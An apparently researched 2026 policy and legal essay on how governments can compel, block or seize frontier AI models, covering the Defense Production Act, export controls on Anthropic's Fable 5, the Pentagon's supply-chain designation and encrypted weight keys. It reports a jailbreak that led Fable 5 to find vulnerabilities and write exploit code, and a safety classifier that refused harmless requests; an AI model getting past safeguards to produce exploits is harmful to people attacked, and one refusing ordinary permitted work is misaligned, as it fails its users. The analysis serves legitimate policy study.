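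Whether the DPA covers this demand depends on whether Claude without the policy is still the same product. The government could argue that it is, because the weights and abilities are identical and only the contract changes. Anthropic could reply that the government is ordering a new product, because the policy is part of the service and Anthropic sells Claude to no one without a policy. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US military's appeals court, thinks Congress would have needed to state such a power clearly, and it did not. Some federal agencies read the Act more broadly.

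The Commerce Department's regulations give Anthropic only weak protection in a dispute with the government. They let a company refuse a priority order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its usual terms of sale, but Commerce can override both exceptions. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government, though he cites Charlie Bullock, who has studied how the Defense Production Act applies to AI, as saying that neither side is certain to win.

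### Retraining the model

An order to drop the usage policy would leave the model's trained refusals in place. Jhallard imagines a government that gets the contract terms it wanted, then finds that the model still refuses to sort what look like intercepted emails. The government goes back to the developer and demands a version without those refusals.

This looks much more like a new product, because the developer would have to create new weights. The Act's text gives the government some support, since its definition of services includes developing critical technology. A court might still reject that reading under the major questions doctrine, which makes judges sceptical when the executive claims vast powers from ambiguous wording. The Supreme Court had recently relied on the doctrine to strike down the core of President Trump's emergency tariffs.

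Rozenshtein compares this demand to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones. In one of those cases, a magistrate judge in New York refused the government's request, concluding that Congress had chosen not to give it that authority. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a procedural law that only fills gaps in other laws. The DPA expressly lets the government compel companies, so the Pentagon would have a better case than the FBI did. Judges might still hesitate to make a company build something at odds with its product.

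Even if the government won in court, it would have trouble enforcing the order. It can give a factory a specification for a ventilator, but it can't easily specify a model that is just as capable and refuses less, because researchers don't fully understand how training for capability and training for fewer refusals affect each other. In jhallard's scenario, the company eventually delivers the new version but takes twice as long as usual. Officials would struggle to tell deliberate delay from ordinary technical difficulty.

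### Handing over the weights

An order to hand over the weights would help the government most, because its own engineers could then try to remove the model's refusals by fine-tuning. But such an order is hard to base on the Defense Production Act (DPA), because a developer that sells only network access could argue that it doesn't supply the weight file. This argument is weaker if the developer already gives copies to cloud companies or installs them on customers' systems, because the government could say it wants the same thing on different terms.

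The Act's history also favours the developer. Title II of the original DPA let the government requisition property, but Congress allowed it to expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. A developer could argue that judges shouldn't read the same power back into Title I. The government could answer that it isn't requisitioning anything because it would pay for a copy and leave the original with its owner, which it couldn't do with a steel mill.

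A president would struggle to seize model weights without a statute. In 1952, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills on his own authority, even in wartime. Congress could pass a new law. Jhallard assumes that a government will find a way to change the rules once the stakes are high enough, and so gives little attention to the current wording of the Defense Production Act.

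The timing of a court challenge matters more when a DPA order is for weights than when it is for access. Defying a DPA order is a crime, so Rozenshtein expects that a developer would obey under protest and immediately ask a judge to suspend the order, which can take only days. A developer that wins can switch off the government's access, but if it has handed over the weights, the government may already have copied them. A judge could tell officials to delete the weights, but the developer would have no good way to check that they had deleted every copy, so it would need to get the order suspended before the handover.

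The threat can work even if the legal case is doubtful because, as Rozenshtein points out, Hegseth didn't need to win in court if Anthropic found the threat credible enough to give in. Anthropic did not give in, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, excluding it from sensitive government systems on security grounds. That designation is hard to reconcile with the threat, because an order under the DPA would have meant that the military couldn't do without Anthropic's technology.

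### Compensation and compelled speech

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property for this purpose. The secret weights of a closed model would probably qualify. This rule entitles the owner to money but doesn't let them refuse a lawful taking.

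The compensation might be modest. Courts generally base it on what the owner lost, not what the government gained, and a developer whose weights the government copies still has its model and its other customers. If the government would have paid $100 million a year for access and the model stayed useful for two years, the developer's loss would be about $200 million. The loss would be far larger if officials passed the weights to competitors or let them leak.

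The First Amendment could be a more serious obstacle, because it can bar a government action entirely. If a developer's training decisions are editorial choices, an order to remove a model's refusals about weapons and surveillance would force the company to express values it rejects. The law on this is unsettled. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court accepted that some selection of content by algorithm is protected expression, but several justices doubted how far that protection extends. The objection is stronger against an order to retrain a model than against an order to hand over existing weights, which would not require the company to create anything new.

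### What a host state could seize

A state can also send police or soldiers into a data centre on its territory, whoever owns the model inside. In the United States, section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the government seize or shut down electronic devices, possibly including computers and servers, in a national emergency. Bullock and colleagues think the government is unlikely to use this power to control AI. Other countries that host data centres have their own emergency laws, or can pass them.

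A state that seizes a data centre may get only unreadable files if the developer has encrypted the stored weights and keeps the key abroad. A server running the model, however, normally needs the weights in its memory in usable form. A state might therefore do better by secretly ordering the data centre's operator to copy them than by shutting down and removing the machines. A developer that learned of the order in time could delete the files or withdraw the key. RAND recommends hardware that never releases the weights as a defence against the strongest attackers, and such hardware would make the weights harder to obtain by either method.

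The state would get the chips in any case, and could use them to run an open-weight model. Jhallard estimates that a government could repurpose an existing data centre within weeks if the recipient could operate it, while new chips can take months or years to arrive. Unlike copying the weights, seizing the hardware would deprive the owner of it. It would probably also make other companies reluctant to build in that country, so a state might gain more by threatening a seizure than by carrying one out.

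### What seizure would not bring

A government that seized weights, or even a whole company, could not make the researchers keep working there. Jhallard describes many of the most important researchers as wealthy and strongly committed to their employer's mission. California doesn't enforce agreements that bar staff from joining competitors, so they can easily leave. In jhallard's scenario, a few senior people resign after the government forces the company to retrain its model. Managers then spend their time reorganising teams, investors lose confidence and customers go elsewhere. The government ends up controlling a company no longer at the frontier.

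In this thought experiment, each step makes the next one worse, but real companies can recover from resignations. Meta provides some supporting evidence. It offered competitors' researchers pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars and still hadn't caught up with the leading developers when jhallard wrote in 2026. If talented people who moved willingly struggle to repeat their earlier success, reluctant ones would probably do worse.

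A government could also wait until AI does more of the research. Jhallard thinks a developer run by a small group of executives would be much easier to control, because governments have long experience of pressuring executives and boards. A developer that automates its staff's work can therefore rely less on them as protection against seizure.

### Export controls and foreign nationals

Export controls give a government the opposite power, to stop a developer from sharing its technology. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires licences to send certain goods, software and technology abroad. Technology here means information necessary to develop or use a controlled item.

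Export controls also apply inside the United States. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign person there, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country. Suppose BIS controlled a model's weights and required a licence to export them to Canada. The developer would also need a licence to let a Canadian engineer on a work visa open the file in San Francisco. The rule does not cover foreigners with permanent residence.

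BIS can impose such a requirement quickly. New controls normally go through a public process, but BIS can send one company an "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately. It has used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

Export controls on weights leave a developer with fewer alternatives in a dispute with its own government. Without a licence, the developer can't legally move its best model to a data centre abroad or sell a copy to a friendlier state. The controls have much less effect on copies that foreigners already have.

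### The January 2025 rule on weights

The Biden administration put model weights on the US export control list in its AI Diffusion Rule, issued on 15 January 2025. The rule covered the weights of certain advanced closed models as well as advanced chips, and companies had until 15 May to comply, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule* (2025).

On 13 May, two days before that deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce its requirements (Morrison Foerster, *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*, 2025). Developers therefore never had to comply with the rule's controls on weights. Commerce still had to publish a formal notice of the rescission, and it said it intended to issue a replacement rule. Some later accounts give the wrong date, including *A Kill Switch for Frontier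 AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), which says Trump rescinded the rule immediately on returning to office, almost four months earlier.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both were the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

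Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) describes it as an "is informed" letter that required export licences. According to the same article, an executive order of 2 June had explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing of new models before release.

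Anthropic shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic explained that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. An internet address can suggest which country someone is in, but the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, such as a French citizen working in Chicago. Anthropic's customers would have faced the same problem with their own staff. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that a company could breach the rules if a foreign employee used an internal tool that sent requests to Fable 5, even indirectly (2026, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*).

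Anthropic's older models stayed available, but its customers could no longer use Fable 5. A foreign customer with a copy of the weights could have kept running the model, though perhaps not legally.

### Two accounts of the security flaw

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way round Fable 5's safeguards, and used it to make the model identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

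David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI adviser, gave the government's side. He said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable, and the government had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. He said Anthropic refused because it put its consumer product before safety. Politico also reported that Anthropic had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily (cited in Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

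Anthropic called the flaw narrow and said at the time that it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. It later tested other models on the same tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had not unlocked any of the cyber abilities that distinguish Mythos 5 from other models.

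Anthropic clearly stood to benefit from this result, but it named the models, so Amazon or the government could repeat the tests. If the result is right, blocking Fable 5 did little to keep these abilities from attackers. The government might still have worried that someone could extend the jailbreak to more dangerous tasks, and the tests on the Amazon examples don't rule that out. Anthropic itself says a model probably can't be made fully resistant to jailbreaks.

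The government's other actions make its motives harder to judge. It reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar cyber abilities, and Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic. Both points fit Anthropic's complaint of unfair treatment, but they don't show that the Commerce Department shared Hegseth's reasons.

### How the controls ended

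Commerce relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. In a letter that day, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the talks had produced "significant progress", according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reported that the department lifted the controls after Anthropic made security commitments.

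Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks risky requests. It said this stopped the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also made four commitments to the government:

- earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, for testing before release
- quick notice of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
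- staff and computing power for joint security research
- work on a shared, voluntary security standard for frontier developers

The classifier blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming and sent them to the less capable Opus 4.8. Some users complained that Fable 5 had become worse and that it refused basic questions about biology.

Anthropic lost its newest public product for 19 days while preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it good reason to settle. Rozenshtein thinks the government also wanted a quick end, because a long ban could have shaken confidence in the whole American AI industry. But the company was losing sales every day, as X was during its suspension in Brazil, and the government got its concessions without taking a copy of the weights.

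It is less clear how much Anthropic gave up. The company had been working with the government on testing for almost two years, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that month that the government should have the power to block models that outside assessors find unacceptably dangerous. Amodei had also wanted protection against arbitrary and politically motivated decisions, but the settlement did not provide it.

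### Controlling the file and controlling remote use

The June order's legal basis was never public, and Commerce lifted the order before any court ruled on it. Whether the order was legal depends largely on what Commerce was controlling.

| What the government controls | Who it affects | Does current export law cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| The weight file | Foreign employees who can open the file, and anyone abroad who would receive a copy | Probably |
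| Dangerous answers, such as help with a cyberattack | Foreign users who can obtain those answers | Arguably |
| Any use over a network | Every foreign user | Doubtful |

Weights are the easiest to fit into export law because the file itself is the technology. When a customer in Berlin asks Claude a question, only text travels to Germany and the weights stay on the server, so a control on the file would not affect ordinary customers. It would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign researchers, possibly including some of those who could fix the safeguards. American developers would also find it harder to hire the foreign talent they depend on.

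A control on a model's answers could apply to customers, since instructions for building a cyber weapon might count as technology under the rules. But to justify blocking every foreign user on this basis, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't reliably stop such answers, a point on which Anthropic and the government disagreed.

Remote use is the hardest to control under existing law. BIS does not regard providing cloud computing services as exporting, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS require licences for remote access to controlled items where the use could pose a serious risk to US national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill's supporters were mainly concerned about Chinese companies renting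 advanced chips that they couldn't legally buy, but the wording isn't limited to chips.

The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, five months before the order to Anthropic. A company challenging a similar order could argue that the bill would be unnecessary if BIS already had this power. That would help its case but might not settle it, because legislators sometimes pass laws to confirm powers an agency arguably has.

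Congress does not appear to have changed the law since. The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Bill Overview*. On 25 June, while Fable 5 was offline, the advocacy group FDD Action was still urging Congress to pass it (FDD Action, 2026, *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act*).

Other proposals would give the government more direct powers over models. A House bill announced in July would let it shut down or restrict risky models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. Under laws like these, the government could block a model without treating answers sent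 to customers abroad as exports, and could block it for Americans too. Neither bill would recall copies that people had already downloaded.

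## Copies installed on government systems

When the Pentagon threatened in February 2026 to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, it already had the model. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon also used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Both sides later had to describe this arrangement in court, so the dispute is unusually good evidence of what a developer controls once a government has a working copy.

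### From the contract to the removal order

The Pentagon and Anthropic had good relations at first. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance from the Pentagon after 18 months of vetting, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 Anthropic's policy for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

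In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, explained in emails to Under Secretary Emil Michael that Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

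Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said that the Pentagon had many other suppliers and that none of them would ever hold a veto over it. He said that if Anthropic did not accept by the 27 February deadline, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February.

The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred every company that did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. He signed the formal determination on 3 March, relying on two laws. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told its departments to remove Anthropic's products from all their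 systems within 180 days, or by the start of September.

Michael was still negotiating with Amodei on 4 March, the day Anthropic received notice of the designation, emailing him new contract language and writing that they were "very close".

### What Anthropic could still do after delivery

The Pentagon's written case against Anthropic was a four-page memo by Michael. He argued that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if it thought someone had crossed its red lines. He said this would leave the military dependent on a black box controlled by a hostile party.

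On 27 August the district court rejected this account of the technology. Anthropic's part in installing the model ends when it hands the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor. The installed model does not change or deteriorate by itself, and Anthropic cannot read its prompts, alter it or shut it down. Each new version is a separate model, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test before the Pentagon decides whether to install it. The testers give the new model prompts that resemble real work and compare its behaviour with set baselines and human answers. Anthropic does not supervise the tests.

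| | Commercial Claude over a network | Claude on a military system |
|---|---|---|
| Trained behaviour | Anthropic can replace the model | Stays the same until the Pentagon installs another model |
| Monitoring | Safeguards can detect harmful use and sometimes stop it | A program records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see, and cannot block anything |
| Usage policy | A contract, which Anthropic can back up by closing the account | A contract only |
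| Shutdown | Anthropic can end access | Anthropic cannot |

The evidence for the right-hand column came from two Anthropic executives, who had an obvious interest in the result. But the Pentagon runs the systems and could have contradicted them. It had also announced an audit of the Anthropic technology it already used, and did not claim that the audit found wrongdoing. By the time the court ruled, the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere with a model in use. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

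Anthropic's two remaining restrictions therefore depended on the Pentagon keeping its word. The company would probably have learned of a breach only from a contractor, a journalist or a leak. Something like this happened after US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an account on a small news site, cites media reports in the court record that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, a software company that works for the military, about the role of Anthropic's technology in the operation.

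Michael took the question as a sign that Anthropic might make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use. Anthropic took no action to stop the use and, according to the court's findings, had no technical way to do so.

### The government's argument about future models

After dropping the claim about interference, the government argued that Anthropic could secretly alter a future model before delivering it. Neural networks are hard to inspect, so testing might miss a change that reflected Anthropic's moral or political views. This is technically possible, and a state would find it hard to rule out hidden behaviour in a stolen model for the same reason.

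The district court did not think this justified the designation. The government had offered no evidence that its own tests were inadequate, and the Pentagon decided when to install each new model, so future models created no urgency. Many other suppliers could also slip unwanted functions into an update. In the court's view, Anthropic differed from them only because it had asked questions and publicly explained why it rejected the Pentagon's terms.

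The law at issue in the California case, section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a sensitive system. The court read this as covering covert acts, but Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. The court also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The government admitted that no law supported Hegseth's order that contractors end all business with the company. The court left the Pentagon free to choose another AI supplier in the normal way.

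Joel Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, thought the judge had underrated the Pentagon's practical problem. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argued that a military can't plan properly when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Michael's account of the negotiations supports this argument. He said that in a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders offered to consider exceptions to a restriction, but the Pentagon would have had to phone the company for permission when it needed one. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, but an officer in the middle of an operation would find it hard to rely on.

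### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Hegseth's second legal basis was the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges to designations under that act. The court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one on 25 September 2026.

The 2018 act defines supply-chain risk more broadly, to include the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, gave both words their plain dictionary meanings. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that they took "manipulate" to mean arranging or controlling something skilfully, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case. The majority accepted that Anthropic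 had noble intentions but held that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

Anthropic told the court that it had no back door and no remote kill switch. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't rely on AI systems that stay "trapped in amber". Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that someone at the hearing in May said AI in three months would be "totally different from the AI of today". Katsas suggested at the same hearing that the Pentagon would still worry about an unpredictable model even if nobody could switch it off remotely.

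The two courts were answering different legal questions, and they considered different risks of the same dependence. The district court is more convincing about sabotage, since a customer that tests each version and chooses when to install it has a reasonable defence. Testing helps much less with the majority's worry, because it lets the Pentagon reject a version it dislikes but not obtain one it wants. If every new Claude came with the same contract and the same trained refusals, the Pentagon would have to accept them, keep an ageing model or change supplier.

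That doesn't explain why the Pentagon needed to designate Anthropic a supply risk. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, argued that a government that dislikes a model can choose not to buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said the main problem was trust and spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines". Also, if the Pentagon had only declined to buy Claude, contractors could still have built it into products they sold to the military. The majority thought Hegseth could make a "clean break" without first examining how every main contractor used the model.

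Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had used "manipulation" to mean deliberate, deceptive attacks, because the act lists it alongside sabotage and the malicious introduction of unwanted functions. She objected that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a security risk by openly enforcing limits in its own contract. Any replacement for Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

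If her prediction is right, the ruling gives the Pentagon considerable leverage over developers that have never refused it anything, even if it has no copy of their weights. They can see what refusal cost Anthropic, which told the California court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

The majority also rejected Anthropic's free speech claim. It reasoned that Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon awarded the company a contract in July 2025 and acted against it only when the company refused a contract term. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces this part of the opinion. The district court had seen retaliation in much the same events, partly because Hegseth's announcement attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and "rhetoric".

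### Where the appeals stand

The ruling left the designation under the 2018 act in force, while the one under section 3252 remained set aside. The appeals court had refused in April to suspend the 2018 act designation during the case. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported then that this designation stops contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts. Civilian agencies may still use Claude.

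On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or a bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to a different kind of threat. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in mid-November (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

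### Why the Pentagon wanted six months of help

The Pentagon had a model that Anthropic could not switch off, but ordered its staff to remove it. It also demanded that Anthropic keep supplying its services for up to six months. Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that time, although Amodei had already offered to help with a transition. Anthropic pointed out in court that the Pentagon was contradicting itself by requiring the company to supply Claude while forbidding other contractors to use it.

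Much of the delay came from the time needed to replace the models. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude at once, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. The military had more work to do because contractors had built Claude into their own products. The contractors would have to find those uses, adapt each one to another model, and get the Pentagon to approve the result. Trade associations told the California court that some of their members would need to re-engineer what they sold to the government. The US was also in an active military conflict, as the D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026) of 8 April noted, so removing a working tool overnight could have caused harm.

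A static copy would have kept working through those six months without Anthropic, but the Pentagon might still have needed the company to fix problems. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that commercial Claude refused some of its requests, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix this. An agency that can't fine-tune the model has to work around such refusals or ask the developer for a different version.

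The Pentagon may also have wanted to keep its licence. It got Claude through contractors and cloud companies, which had their own agreements with Anthropic. If Anthropic had ended those agreements, the installed weights would still have worked, but the companies might have been reluctant to run them without permission. The government itself faced less legal risk. Even if copyright covers weights, US law lets the owner claim money for the government's unauthorised use but not stop it, and the same rule protects contractors that act with the government's authorisation. A contractor could still worry about being sued for breach of contract or losing access to Anthropic's models for its commercial work.

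A lack of trust in Anthropic best explains the removal itself. The more plausible fear is that the Pentagon would become dependent on a supplier that might refuse it something else later. Michael would also have had reason to want even the installed copy gone if he believed that Anthropic might hide something in a model, but the government's behaviour makes it hard to believe that he did. An official who feared sabotage would hardly leave the model in military systems for another 180 days, or tell Anthropic that a deal was close. By April, the White House was also discussing Anthropic's newer Mythos model with the company.

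The district court gave a harsher explanation, that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. If so, the removal order is weak evidence of how useful the installed copy was, because officials were willing to give up a good tool to punish its maker. They also had other suppliers, and a government without a comparable alternative would have had a much stronger reason to keep the copy running.

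### OpenAI's model at Los Alamos

OpenAI has supplied a model to Los Alamos National Laboratory, a New Mexico laboratory that designs nuclear weapons for the US government. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would work with Microsoft to install one of its o-series reasoning models on the laboratory's Venado supercomputer. Researchers at two related laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, were to share the model, and Los Alamos planned to run Venado on a classified network.

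Los Alamos was better placed than most holders of a copy because it already had the chips and engineers. If the network has no outside connection, OpenAI presumably can't read the laboratory's questions or end its access remotely, which puts OpenAI in much the same technical position as Anthropic.

OpenAI described a more personal form of oversight for nuclear security work. It promised a selective review of how the laboratories would use the model, with advice from OpenAI researchers who held security clearances. People working alongside the users can notice things that OpenAI couldn't learn from a usage policy. However, secrecy rules would limit what they could tell OpenAI's managers, and the government can withdraw their clearances. The announcement included no licence terms and did not cover what would happen to the model in a dispute between OpenAI and the government. No public dispute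 has tested the arrangement.

Los Alamos also shows how a government can benefit from having models from several developers. In early March 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the laboratory, told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Anthropic's Claude. A laboratory with another developer's model on its own computer could obey such an order more easily than one that relied only on Claude.

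### Keys that expire and chips that guard the weights

A developer could keep more control over an installed copy by encrypting the weight file so that nobody can use it without a long secret number called a key. Encryption alone isn't enough, because the customer's computer needs the key to run the model, and an administrator who can read the key can permanently decrypt the file.

Hardware-bound encryption is meant to keep the weight key away from the administrator. The manufacturer builds a secret into each processor that is supposed never to leave it. When the computer starts, the processor signs a statement of which software is running, a step called attestation. The developer's key server checks the signature and compares the software with an approved list. If both checks pass, the server sends the weight key, encrypted so that only that processor can read it. The machine decrypts the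 weights only in a protected area, where the model can answer questions but the administrator can't copy the file. Nvidia has offered a version of this protection on its AI chips since the H100.

The developer can also make the key expire, so that the software deletes it after a set date and the model stops until the developer issues another. This requires a clock that the customer can't turn back, and on an isolated network someone has to carry each new key in by hand.

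How much leverage this gives the developer depends on how long the keys last:

shortest time left after a refusal = key lifetime − time between renewals

If the developer issued 210-day keys and renewed them every 30 days, the customer would always have at least 180 days left when the developer refused a renewal, the same period that the Pentagon allowed for removing Claude. With 30-day keys renewed on the same schedule, it could have almost no time left. The longer keys would still let the developer end the customer's use, but the customer would first have time to install a replacement.

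Keys can restrict which machines run a model, for how long and with which monitoring software, but they can't reliably restrict what the model is used for. An analyst's request to match names across two lists could be part of a payroll check or of the mass surveillance that Anthropic prohibits. A filter on the machine could refuse requests that mention Americans, but it would also block lawful work, and users could evade it by replacing the names with numbers. Anthropic's two restrictions depend mostly on what people do with the model's answers, which no chip can detect.

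Physical possession also favours the customer. In October 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack that extracts secret keys from protected areas of Intel and AMD processors. The attacker taps the connection between processor and memory with equipment that costs less than $1,000. A cloud company can guard its machines against this kind of tampering, but a government that owns the machines could do the tampering itself, and it has well-funded laboratories. Hardware protection would probably stop an ordinary contractor from copying a model, but might only delay a determined state.

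### Why a military buyer may refuse such controls

An expiring key is very close to the kill switch that Michael feared. The model could stop working in a war even if the developer never meant to disable it, because a ship or remote base might be unable to receive a new key in time. An enemy that destroyed or broke into the key server might disable every copy at once. Attestation would also reveal to the developer which machines the military was using and what software they ran, which may be secret.

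The D.C. Circuit's ruling has made these controls riskier for developers too. If declining to allow a function counts as denying it, regardless of motive, a company that can let a military model expire has given the Pentagon a clear reason to exclude it. Anthropic's best argument in California was that it had no such power. Unless the full court changes the ruling, developers may have to choose between American defence contracts and technical control over installed models.

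A military buyer might still want the encryption, because it also makes weights harder for foreign spies to steal. But it could insist on running the key server itself. The encryption would then help protect the developer against theft by outsiders, but the developer couldn't cut off its customer by withholding the key. The two sides could also give a spare key to a third party, who would release it if the developer went bankrupt or a war cut off communications. They would have to agree on who decides whether those conditions have been met, and the Pentagon is unlikely to let anyone else decide that during a war.

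## Withholding newer versions

A developer that can't switch off an installed copy of its model can still refuse to supply newer versions. The installed copy keeps its abilities but falls behind as the developer and its competitors train better models, so control over newer versions is the developer's main remaining leverage.

How much a refusal hurts depends on what else the government can get:

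loss from a refusal = value of the newest model − value of the best alternative

The government's best alternative to a newer version may be the copy it already holds, a competitor's model or an open-weight model. If any of these meets its needs about as well as the newest model, the developer has little leverage. For withholding to work, the government must also believe that the next model will be much better and that the developer would keep refusing to supply it.

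### Uses where a fixed ability is enough

Many government tasks don't require better performance over time. A tax office that uses a model to sort letters by subject needs it to sort them correctly, and the office isn't competing with anyone. The model won't know about laws passed after its training, but officials can include the text of a new law in their request.

How a model compares with newer ones matters when an opponent has a model too, as in cyber conflict. Suppose a defender scans its software with an old model and repairs every flaw the model finds. An attacker with the same model will then find little, but one with a newer model can look for flaws that the old one missed. The old model also becomes less useful for attacking others, because other defenders are repairing the flaws it can find.

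A seemingly routine use can become competitive. For example, a benefits agency's fraud checks may work well until fraudsters start writing their claims with a newer model.

In competitive uses, the effect of withholding a new model also depends on who else gets it. If the developer withholds it from everyone, the state is no further behind its opponents than before. If the developer supplies an opponent but not the state, the state falls behind at once, so selective refusal is the stronger threat.

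### How quickly a copy falls behind

The Remote Labor Index gives a rough measure of how quickly AI models age. It scores AI agents by the share of real freelance projects on which their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Someone still using the best agent from October 2025 would have completed about one project to that standard for every 16 that the new leader completed.

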